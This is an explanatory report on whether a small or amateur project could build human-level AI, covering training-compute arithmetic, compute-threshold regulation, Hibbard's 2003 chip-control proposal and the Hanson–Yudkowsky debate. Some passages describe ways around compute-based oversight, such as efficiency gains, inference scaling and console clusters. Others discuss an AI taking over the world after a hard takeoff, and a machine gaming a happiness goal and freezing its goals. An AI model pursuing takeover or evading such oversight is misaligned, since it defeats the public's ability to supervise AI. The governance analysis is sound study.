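# Could a small or amateur project build human-level AI, and who should be trusted to build it?

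## The question and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is AI that can learn and do roughly all the intellectual work a capable person can. The organisations pursuing it most visibly are very large. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most argument about who will build human-level AI and how governments should supervise the builders therefore concerns a handful of companies.

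Some people think a small project could build human-level AI by extending existing methods of teaching and ordinary programming. A small project here means one person, a hobby group, or a small team with at most a few dozen specialised chips and no large institution behind it. If this view is right, such a project would be hard to detect, and rules written for large companies would not cover it. Otherwise, much of the worry about hobbyists is unnecessary, and regulators can concentrate on a few well-known laboratories.

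### Two senses of education

The "teaching" in this claim can mean two quite different things.

Building human-level AI can mean writing a fairly simple program that can learn, then raising its ability through experience, lessons and correction, much as parents and teachers do with a child. This approach assumes that most of the intelligence comes from the teaching, so the program can stay small. Even if that is true, the teaching may take a long time. Bill Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, pointed out that people need decades of learning before their intelligence matures. He thought a superintelligent machine might learn faster than a person but still need much more experience.

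It can also mean teaching people to build AI systems. Free courses, published code and published research let people learn this without joining an AI company. A course increases the number of people who could make good use of whatever computing power they can get, but it doesn't reduce the computing power that a given method needs.

Evidence for the claim in one sense is not evidence for it in the other. Even if a million people graduated from excellent online courses, that would not show whether a simple program can develop into a capable mind. And if such a program exists but only three people understand it, the situation is very different from one in which any diligent student could build it. The claim is most worrying if it is true in both senses, so that the method is simple and a great many people know how to use it.

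### Three questions, in order

The topic divides into three questions: whether a small project could build human-level AI, whether anyone could notice it doing so, and who should be allowed to try. The order matters because each answer changes what the next question is about.

If a small project cannot build human-level AI, every serious builder is a large organisation with a data centre, a huge electricity bill and many employees. An authority that monitors those organisations may be monitoring every builder that matters, and requiring its permission has some force because it can see who ignores a refusal. The choice of who should build human-level AI is then among companies, governments and perhaps international bodies.

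If a small project can build human-level AI, watching the large organisations is still useful but no longer enough. The authority would also have to watch ordinary computers, the people who use them, or the materials they download. The word "allowed" also loses much of its meaning, because it assumes that somebody can forbid the work. The remaining questions are how builders behave when nobody is watching, and whether a trustworthy builder succeeds before a reckless one.

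An in-between case deserves as much attention as the other two. A small project might never be able to build human-level AI from nothing, but might be able to build it from a system that a large laboratory had already published. The time to intervene would then be before publication, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall such a system after its release. Whoever society trusts to build the large systems also decides whether to publish them, and so partly decides what small projects can do afterwards.

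A small project might build human-level AI in at least three ways. It might find a design that needs very little computing power, which *Foom & Doom 1* calls "brain in a box in a basement". Known methods might become cheap enough for it to afford. Or it might start from work that others have published. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know what building such a system involves.

### Training, running and FLOP

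Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Most of today's leading AI systems are instead built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Many of these parameters set the strength of a connection between two simple processing units. Engineers arrange the units in layers, so that each layer's output is the next layer's input. The model acquires its parameter values in training rather than from a programmer.

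Training a language model starts with a stretch of text whose next word is hidden. The model guesses the word. The training procedure compares the guess with the real word, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The model's ability to use grammar and facts comes from these adjustments, not from rules or facts that someone typed in.

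This first stage, called pre-training, requires the most computation. Bengio and colleagues describe it as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first designed for computer graphics and which are good at doing many simple calculations at once. The later stages require less computation. In fine-tuning, developers train the existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as medical images. They may also reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

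Fine-tuning and distillation both require an existing model, which is expensive to train from scratch. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, therefore matter greatly to small projects.

The unit for this work is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Our World in Data defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of decimal numbers. People also use the abbreviation for speed, which causes confusion. In this report, FLOP means an amount of work, like kilometres travelled, and FLOP per second means the speed of a chip, like kilometres per hour. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

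Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how that research group fills in its database of models, gives a rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

The 6 is the sum of the FLOP used in two steps. Passing one example forwards through the model takes about 2 FLOP per connection, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. In a language model, an example is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Training a model with one billion parameters once on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

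The other way to get the figure is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. Epoch AI does this for iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT. Its training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100, a chip with a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Chips in large training runs typically manage only 30–50% of their top speed because they spend time waiting for data. At 30%, the total comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. One V100 working at the same rate would finish the billion-parameter model above in a little over five weeks, which a hobbyist could easily manage.

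At the other end of the scale, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Three dozen V100s would need roughly 2,300 years to do that much computation. The V100 is an old chip and newer ones are many times faster, but not fast enough for a small project to match the largest laboratories' scale with the same methods. Anyone who thinks a small project could succeed must therefore assume that it has a head start or a method that needs less compute.

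Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less computation than training it. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A thousand-token answer from the billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, roughly sixty million times less than its training. A machine that could never have trained a model may therefore run it comfortably, provided the parameters fit in its memory.

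Several proposals for governing AI rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computing power used in training above which a law or treaty applies. This lets regulators focus on a few potentially dangerous models and leave the rest alone. The approach is attractive because a very large training run needs a great many chips, which are hard to hide. However, a model can still fall below the threshold in two ways.

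One is better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. As it improves, training a model as capable as last year's takes less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that dangerous models would then become trainable below the threshold, so governments would have to lower it. If efficiency kept improving, training would fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, and a project could go unnoticed. In the extreme case, a single consumer GPU would be enough, and the paper argues that governance through computing power would probably be infeasible by then.

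The other way is to use more computing power when the model runs. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it works through many intermediate steps before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers someone who uses 100,000 times as much computing power on a few important tasks, and so gets the performance of a more powerful tier of model from one that fell below the threshold. A regulator would then have to know how people were using the model as well as how much training it had received. For the billion-parameter model, a 100,000-fold increase on that thousand-token answer comes to about an hour and a half on one V100. A small project can therefore afford the computing, at least for a few tasks with a small model. It is harder to say how much ability the extra computing adds, and no amount of it guarantees that a weak model will become a strong one.

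### Human-level and dangerous

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is not a proper definition. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a label many authors use for much the same thing.) People differ enormously in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the scores, so "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. Humans also aren't general in any formal sense, since their competence fits the fairly narrow range of situations they grew up in. The paper concludes that the term is a sociological comparison and cannot support a theory. That seems right, but a rough comparison is good enough for discussing what a small project might build. Two people may still disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

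People are more likely to disagree about whether a small project could build human-level AI if they start with different definitions of it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) samples several definitions, including one based on automating most of the tasks people do for pay and another that requires only a system at least as intelligent as an average human. A third definition, Wozniak's test, requires a robot body.

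A system's breadth (the range of tasks it can do) is separate from its level (how well it does them). *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale on which a system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, "expert" above 90%, "virtuoso" above 99% and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go but not competent at anything else. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves the term "full AGI" for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or beyond expert level. Human-level AI, as defined at the start of this section, has the same breadth but only has to match a capable person, not the best specialist in every field.

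A system can be dangerous without being human-level AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists expert-level virology among the capabilities that should drive policy, and notes that a system could be a national security concern yet not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. Models clearly below human level may also be dangerous. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulates the computing power that various campaigns of social harm would need if they used models light enough for consumer devices, and finds that ordinary hardware could carry out many of them. The simulations do not measure how much damage the campaigns would do.

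A human-level system is also not necessarily dangerous. One copy, running at human speed on an isolated machine, with no harmful aims and with builders who check its work, might be about as threatening as one capable colleague. The danger depends largely on what the system is trying to do, what it can access, and how many copies there are. The number of copies could grow easily, because running a model costs much less than training one. If a human-level system fits on a desktop computer, anyone with a thousand desktops can run a thousand copies.

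Whether a small project could build human-level AI is a separate question from whether it could build a system that does serious harm, and the answers may well differ. Someone can commit fraud with a small language model, but that is no evidence that an amateur is close to building human-level AI. Even if an authority concluded that no amateur could build human-level AI, it would still have to deal with the fraud.

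## The 2003 exchange between Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Goertzel on regulating AI

In May 2003, subscribers to two public mailing lists, SL4 and AGI, argued about whether a government could make AI safe by regulating it. Bill Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit that hoped to build a safe superhuman AI. Ben Goertzel led an AI project called Novamente. All three expected machines to pass human intelligence eventually, and they called the very rapid improvement that would come at some point afterward "the singularity".

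The exchange is useful because Hibbard eventually drafted a specific rule, which set a threshold of 10^15 operations per second to separate dangerous computers from ordinary ones. Some single chips are now faster than that.

### Who would own the dangerous machines

Hibbard (2003) started the argument on 9 May with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. The Singularity Institute (SIAI) had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It also thought rules were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get safety right. Hibbard thought this put far too much trust in the good intentions of individuals.

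Hibbard expected individual researchers to produce the breakthrough ideas but to lose control of them. A wealthy organisation could read the published work, hire the researcher or buy the results, and a government could seize them, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. He therefore expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He thought the owners would give these AIs goals such as profit or military power, and that only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could make them do otherwise.

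Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that history also teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions and competence of governments. He argued that few people want to destroy the world, so the thing to fear is somebody doing it by accident. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. With enough computing power, people who did not understand intelligence might still produce it by brute force, but they could not produce a safe AI that way. He also said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood the subject well enough to have written them. He saw no chance of enforcing safe design on a builder who opposed it.

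He then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and rejected them all. They included that an AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, that everyone has much the same theory of how to build one, and that a government employee can tell from a design whether it is safe.

Hibbard answered on 11 May that he had never called safe AI easy, and that an AI's power depends on efficient algorithms as well as on computing resources. But he argued that important algorithms had proved impossible to keep secret for long, so powerful organisations would always get them. This is a good reason to doubt that a lone inventor could stay ahead. Hibbard did not draw the further conclusion that if algorithms leak to large organisations, they leak to small ones too, and then only hardware separates a company from a hobbyist.

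Hibbard modeled the inspection of AI designs on nuclear power, where government workers already judge whether a design is safe. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a reactor inspector can check temperatures, pressures and wall thickness against known limits, and nobody in 2003 had equivalent measurements for a machine's goals. Hibbard also mentioned that Americans had stopped building nuclear plants because they doubted the plants were safe, which is evidence that a democracy can halt a technology but not that it can supervise one well.

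### Goertzel's question about speed

In a message of 23 May, Goertzel said he thought Hibbard and Yudkowsky were really disagreeing about how quickly AI would arrive. Some people expected a hard takeoff, in which AI rises from unimpressive to far above human ability within days, weeks or a few months. Goertzel thought this would come from a radical insight into AI design, followed by a run of successful self-improvement in one particular system. Others expected a soft takeoff, in which AI approaches gradually and there is time for regulation and peer review. Goertzel himself guessed that the takeoff would be "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard quoted the message at the start of a long reply on 26 May.

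Yudkowsky's concerns and Hibbard's timeline explain much of their disagreement. Yudkowsky had said that he was concerned with AIs that could rapidly improve themselves, and that he might dismiss the rest as ordinary politics. Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be perhaps decades away, with years or decades more before the singularity. One of his reasons was the grounding problem: a machine cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word "horse" to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He thought solving this would take much faster computers than AI researchers were then using.

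Hibbard's plan depended on AI developing slowly, because he wanted regulation to start only after some project had achieved a breakthrough and the public had become frightened. He thought regulation in 2003 would be counterproductive. He acknowledged that regulation would come too late if the breakthrough led to a hard takeoff.

He saw three choices: prohibit AI, leave it alone, or regulate it. He ruled out prohibition because people would want the wealth that AI creates, and because it would be "technically impossible" to stop people building outlaw AIs, especially as the technology matured, without halting technological progress worldwide. The first argument was already familiar on such lists. In 2000, a contributor to the thread *Let's hear Eugene's ideas* had called it extremely unlikely that a government would outlaw "intelligent" software once it was a huge market.

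Hibbard therefore claimed only that regulation would slow illegal projects down, not that it would stop them all. They would have to hide their large computers, network use and talented staff, while projects that cooperated could work in the open with government money. Secrecy would not last long in a wealthy, open society full of whistle-blowers. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". His argument about the motives of corporations and armies makes a high figure understandable, but it does not justify near-certainty.

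He admitted that countries that refused to regulate AI were a "disturbing problem". But he argued that non-democracies were gradually disappearing, and that democracies were richer and might build a safe AI first.

### The draft rule

Yudkowsky then issued a challenge that, he said, no previous advocate of regulation had met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. This was a fair request, since Alignment Forum's *Regulation and AI risk*, a much later summary of the debate, still describes several advocates of regulation as vague on the details.

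In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) took up the challenge on 29 May by proposing a rule. He first warned that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine his ideas. The rule would cover any machine that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second and that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time. Such a machine could start with only one goal, human happiness, which experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise in faces, voices and body language.

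N had to be high enough to leave ordinary computing unregulated and low enough to exclude intelligence significantly greater than a human's. He guessed 10^15, based on the opinions of various experts. Harmless learning programs that needed a faster machine could get exemptions case by case, with inspections to confirm what they were doing. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

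He offered two ways of enforcing this. Under the strict one, only the government could develop non-exempt learning machines above the limit. The government would run something like the Manhattan Project, with contractors and perhaps several competing designs, and the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews. A project that large would also attract designers who might otherwise work for an illegal one.

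The looser version kept the government project but also licensed others. Each licensed project would have inspectors embedded in its design team, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that the design complied.

Hibbard proposed using the chips themselves to find unlicensed projects. Although anyone can buy chips, few factories make them, so every chip above a certain speed could be built with a mechanism that detects when it is part of a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem. The mechanism would shut the chip down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. He borrowed the idea from TCPA, an industry scheme that he opposed and thought might put copyright protection in every chip.

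Hibbard set the speed for these chips at N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000, so with N at 10^15 it would be 10^12 or 10^11 operations per second. It would take at least M chips below that speed to reach the limit, so small clusters of them could stay legal. A stricter measure would take the faster chips off the open market and supply them only to certified, inspected server centres. Hibbard thought ordinary users would hardly notice, since they mainly need local computing power for pictures and sound, and a chip doing 10^12 operations per second should be plenty for that. He added that the technology then driving chip improvement was predicted to reach its own limit at about that speed.

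The police would also look for the people involved. An ambitious AI project needs expert designers, and many others would know something about it. The police could recruit informers among them, as they do in any criminal community, because such people take bribes, fall out and turn each other in. Treaties like those on certain weapons would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, and an international body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would coordinate inspections. Three years later, in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) was still recommending treaties on intelligent weapons.

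### Garages and wild cards

Hibbard admitted that everybody loves to root for the small garage operation, but he thought there was an "overwhelming probability" that machine intelligence would first appear in a very large facility. He linked to a photograph of one that ran at 4×10^13 operations per second. This was the Earth Simulator, a Japanese climate-research machine and then the world's fastest supercomputer. His limit was 25 times higher, so it would not have applied to any computer in 2003.

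Motivation was another reason to doubt that a garage project could succeed. Hal, in *Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, had argued that if AI research were illegal, hobbyists would need an almost ideological commitment to keep going, because the reward was so distant. He expected a few small, slow, uncoordinated efforts, with little chance of anonymous hackers producing a superhuman AI. His argument sounds plausible for a project lasting decades, but less convincing for one that is short or brings in money along the way.

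Hibbard then listed three "wild cards" that could upset his plan. In the first, a new technology such as quantum computing lets anyone with $100 million build devices that perform 10^30 operations per second. In the second, Novamente reaches human-level intelligence with just 10^11 operations per second. In the third, Saddam Hussein, whose government had fallen the month before, spends four truckloads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and a team of AI geniuses in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

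The PlayStation case is a joke, but it exposes a real gap in the chip controls. Sony advertised the console at 6.2 billion operations per second, far below even the lower value of N/M, so its chip would contain no detection mechanism and anybody could buy one. A million consoles would total 6.2×10^15 operations per second, six times the limit. In practice, slow connections between the consoles would waste most of that speed, and the site would need tens of megawatts of electricity, so inspectors might well find it by other means.

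Novamente is the more serious case because there the small-project claim comes with a figure for computing power. A system that needs only 10^11 operations per second uses one ten-thousandth of the limit and could run on a single chip that even the strictest version of the plan would leave on open sale. Hibbard answered only that no plan can meet every contingency and that strategy must adapt.

### Congress, or the institute

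The replies that Hibbard quoted the next day criticized the happiness goal and the legislature, but not the chip controls. Yudkowsky argued that a machine could satisfy the goal with vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. He and Hibbard had already argued in December 2002 about teaching a machine values from human happiness. In *FAI and SSSM*, Yudkowsky (2002) predicted that such a machine would freeze its goals as soon as it could modify itself.

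Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was dangerous because it "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". He added that democracy had "known bugs", and that people who felt the voters were behind them would not have enough humility to survive the singularity. A week earlier Samantha (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, had made a similar complaint about the public, writing that most people could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Hibbard saw these views as contempt for ordinary people, and said they reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

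Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the SIAI. Yudkowsky had also said that he wasn't given to passing regulations, but that if he were, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards and penalties, would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

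Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the happiness goal. An inspector would have to know what a machine will do once it is far more capable, and neither man could say how to find that out. The objection is much weaker against a limit on speed, because a legislator can count chips without understanding minds.

### The 2003 limit and present chips

Hibbard's limit is stated in "mathematical operations" without specifying a number format, so comparing it with modern hardware requires some care. A chip can store each number in 64 bits, or in 32, 16, 8 or even 4, which is less precise but much faster. Climate simulations like those on the Earth Simulator normally use 64 bits, while much AI training uses 16 or fewer.

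The figures below are the makers' stated peak speeds. The B200 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and the RTX 5090 is an Nvidia gaming card.

| Hardware | Number format | Operations per second | Compared with 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | 64-bit | 4×10^13 | one twenty-fifth |
| One B200 | 64-bit | about 4×10^13 | about one twenty-fifth |
| One B200 | 16-bit | 2.25×10^15 | just over twice |
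| One RTX 5090 | 32-bit | 1.05×10^14 | about a tenth |
| One RTX 5090 | 16-bit | 2.1×10^14 | about a fifth |
| One RTX 5090 | 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3.4×10^15 | over three times |

One B200 thus roughly equals Hibbard's entire photographed facility, even in the format that suits the facility best. In the 16-bit format, one B200 exceeds the limit. A gamer would need five RTX 5090s to reach the limit at 16 bits, or one if the regulator accepted the advertised 4-bit figure, which assumes the card can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Eight of the older V100 chips from the previous section would also reach the limit. A small project with a few dozen chips would be well over it.

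The limit on individual chips is even more outdated. Apple advertised that the AI circuitry in its 2023 iPhone 15 Pro could perform 35 trillion operations per second, 35 times the speed Hibbard thought was plenty for home use. Under his strictest measure, Apple could sell that phone's chip only to certified server centres.

A government could raise N every year, but only up to a point. N had to stay above the power of ordinary computers, which keep getting faster, and low enough to exclude minds well above human level. If his experts were right about that upper limit, faster hardware doesn't change it. Once ordinary devices pass the limit, no value of N can meet both requirements, and inspecting the exceptions one by one becomes hopeless when they include a large share of the world's phones.

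None of this shows that a B200 can be as intelligent as a person. Hibbard called 10^15 a guess, and the chip would also need a suitable program. It also doesn't show that the owner of a B200 can train a frontier model, because training depends on the total number of operations, not just on speed. A machine running at exactly 10^15 operations per second performs about 3.2×10^22 operations in a year, so it would need over 3,000 years to reach the 10^26 FLOP of the largest recent training runs. Yet a B200 working at 30% of its top 16-bit speed could train the billion-parameter model from the previous section in about two days. The same limit would therefore have applied to a great many harmless projects, and would have been a very poor measure of how close any of them was to the frontier.

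A speed limit made more sense for the kind of machine Hibbard imagined, which keeps learning as long as it runs. Most current models keep their parameters fixed after training. A court might decide that such a model no longer "learns" in Hibbard's sense, and then anyone could run it on a computer of any speed. Current laws with compute thresholds mostly count total training compute, which addresses the first difficulty but not this one.

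### Which arguments needed the hardware to stay slow

Hibbard's numbers clearly assumed that a serious AI project would need an enormous facility. So did his confidence that the police would notice such a project by its consumption. His reliance on informers assumed a large staff, since a person working alone has no colleagues who might fall out with them and report the project. The licences and embedded inspectors depended on hardware less obviously, because an inspector can only join a team that someone has found.

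His argument about chip factories has held up much better. It assumes only that few companies can make advanced chips, however fast those chips become. This is still true, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes both the B200 and the RTX 5090 for Nvidia. His argument about motives does not depend on hardware either, because corporations want profit whatever computers they use.

Most of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on how fast computers are. If nobody can specify what makes a mind safe, a legislature can't either, and faster computers don't help. But his fear of brute force does depend on hardware, and it gives a government a reason to act. If enough computing power makes careless people dangerous, a government can reduce the danger by keeping that power from them, even without a theory of safe minds. Yudkowsky eventually reached a similar conclusion. His much later essay *Pausing AI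 Developments Isn't Enough* calls for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

In 2003 Yudkowsky offered very little in place of regulation. Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the SIAI meant to build AI before anyone else and have it take over before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce the SIAI's design except through government. This is a good question because the SIAI was a small project too. Its assurance that the most advanced projects would have the researchers best able to handle safety was a hope about the people involved, and it would apply equally to any other small group with a high opinion of itself.

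## Whether a small team could find a design that needs little computing power

The SIAI had a few staff and no supercomputer, so it could hope to build a safe AI before anyone else only if the work depended more on understanding minds than on having computing power. Goertzel's picture of a hard takeoff, which starts with one radical insight into AI design, relied on the same assumption. People still defend that assumption, and their best evidence is the human brain.

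### The argument from the brain

The argument that a small team could find such a design has several steps, and the later ones are less certain. Brains show that a physical process can produce human-level intelligence on about 20 watts. Newborn babies can't speak or add, so adults must have learned most of what they know. The rules for that learning have to fit in the genome, which is small. So a fairly short program could produce a mind, a few people could find that program, and existing computers could run it. In 1950, Alan Turing similarly proposed building a machine like a child and educating it.

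The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter takes 2 bits to record and the whole genome takes about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections and can only hold rules for growing a brain and changing it with experience.

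Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, makes this case in *Foom & Doom 1*. He points out that the roughly 25,000 genes that specify the brain also have to specify the rest of the body, down to the hair follicles. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm spread over 100 million similar units. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which nobody had needed on the African savannah.

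All this puts a high upper limit on the length of the learning rules. At 40 characters a line, 775 megabytes is a program of 19 million lines. One commenter on the essay thinks only about a megabyte of the genome codes for the brain, which would be 25,000 lines, but adds that people may need a long time to work out what those lines do. A living cell also has to interpret the genome, so some of the complexity may be in the cell.

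The later steps don't follow from the size of the genome, because a short program can be extremely hard to find and can take a very long time to run. Natural selection takes only a few lines to describe, but it needed billions of years to produce a brain. Whether a small team could afford the computing needs a separate estimate.

### The human-lifetime estimate

One way to get an estimate is to work out how much computing a brain does while it grows up. Nobody knows the brain's speed in FLOP per second, since nerve cells don't do decimal arithmetic. A common middle guess is 10^15, which happens to be Hibbard's limit. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17. Ten years is about 3.2 × 10^8 seconds, so the middle guess gives:

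10^15 FLOP per second × 3.2 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Thirty years would give about 10^24. Carlsmith's range could move either figure a hundredfold in either direction.

In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter estimates that 3 × 10^23 FLOP costs roughly $200,000 and expects the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The current estimate looks low at ordinary rental rates. The H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that preceded the B200, can do about 10^15 16-bit FLOP per second at most. At 30% of that speed, one H100 would need about 280,000 hours. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) quotes a price of $73 for three hours on eight H100s, or about $3 per chip-hour. At that rate the total is about $850,000, or $500,000 if the chips reach 50% of their top speed, which a start-up could afford. A small project that already owned three dozen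 B200s could do the same work in under five months.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed, and the lifetime estimate leaves it out. If every synapse needs one byte, a copy of the brain's connections takes up 100 terabytes. Three dozen B200s hold about 7 terabytes, and an RTX 5090 gaming card holds 32 gigabytes. A gaming card would be enough only if a few tens of billions of numbers could replace 100 trillion synapses. That may be possible, because nobody knows how much useful information a synapse stores.

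A team with enough computing power would also need the right algorithm. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, which is almost exactly the lifetime figure, but the model was nowhere near human-level AI. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 70 times the lifetime figure. The estimate implies only that hardware prices probably wouldn't stop someone who already had the brain's learning rules.

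Finding the rules could take far more computing. A child starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 "bio anchors" report made the lifetime estimate well known among AI forecasters, also estimated that animal nervous systems did about 10^41 FLOP of computing over the whole of evolution, which is more than anyone can buy. Good ideas would let a team skip some of that search, but there is no reliable way to estimate how much. Some people also doubt that the finished algorithm would need little computing. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects that whatever is missing for human-like learning will need more computing, but allows that this may be a failure of imagination.

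### One large insight or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about AI breakthroughs from June to December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They debated the subject again in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky supported the motion that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did.

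The claim that a small team's AI could take over the world is much stronger than the claim that a small team could build human-level AI, but both depend heavily on how "chunky" the undiscovered insights about thinking are. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) called this the key issue. If the insights are very large, one team might find a powerful one and build an AI around it. That AI would then find the next insight faster than all the rival teams put together, and within weeks it would know more than the rest of the world. If the insights are small, every team contributes a few and copies the others, and nobody gets far ahead. A small team would then have very little hope, because it would need thousands of improvements and larger groups would have more people to find them.

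Yudkowsky used chimpanzees as part of his evidence. Humans completely dominate these close relatives, and no chimpanzee can work as a scientist, so it seems a modest change in brain design can make an enormous difference. Hanson thought culture explained the gap. Once people had language and free hands, they could pass on what they learned, and useful knowledge accumulated over generations. Chimpanzees had too little culture for this to start.

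Yudkowsky also noted that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, as if the tasks shared a common factor. Hanson replied that brain chemistry could produce that pattern, and so could clever people marrying each other. Yudkowsky also mentioned the invention of science, which brought progress in many fields at once. Hanson answered that science required a large enough community in regular contact, not a change in anyone's brain.

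The cultural explanation is plausible, but a small, late change in the brain could still have had very large effects. Something had to make language possible, and Hanson himself said that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. An AI that could learn from human culture also wouldn't have to wait thousands of years for it to accumulate, since much of it is now online.

Hanson first cited research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. He added that older AI researchers usually recognise a "new" architecture as a rearrangement of old ones, and that most successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He put particular weight on how much knowledge a system has. Yudkowsky admired the architecture of Doug Lenat's program Eurisko, but Lenat had concluded from it that the main obstacle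 was content, because a system with more knowledge can learn faster. Lenat went on to build CYC, a huge store of common-sense knowledge, though Hanson admitted that it still didn't learn quickly.

The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Later work on language models gives Hanson some support about content. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of what forecasters credit to better algorithms comes from better data, although he relies on experience and presents no detailed evidence. Byrnes also gives data more credit than algorithms. Matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, now costs 600 times less, and his rough guess is that better data contributed a factor of 8 and better learning algorithms a factor of 5, with cheaper hardware and engineering making up the rest.

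### Christiano's objection and Byrnes's answer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, objected based on how technologies usually develop. He argued that if an invention would be extremely profitable, many people are already looking for it, and they will usually build and sell a mediocre version first, which attracts more competitors. A small group can surprise everyone with a finished version only if all the others overlooked the idea and the mediocre stage was very short or invisible.

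In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that such surprises are rare. His examples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most of these don't help his case much, since nobody was spending billions of dollars to find them. The chain reaction is a closer match, because Leo Szilard thought of it on his own in 1933. But turning it into a bomb took one of the largest industrial projects in history, and the government controlled it. Hibbard expected much the same to happen to AI researchers with good ideas.

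Byrnes also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize for a proof. People have failed to prove it for a long time, and the proof might still look simple once somebody finds it. Similarly, a better AI design could exist even though nobody has found one. But this makes success less likely for small teams, because most amateurs will probably miss an idea that all the professionals have missed.

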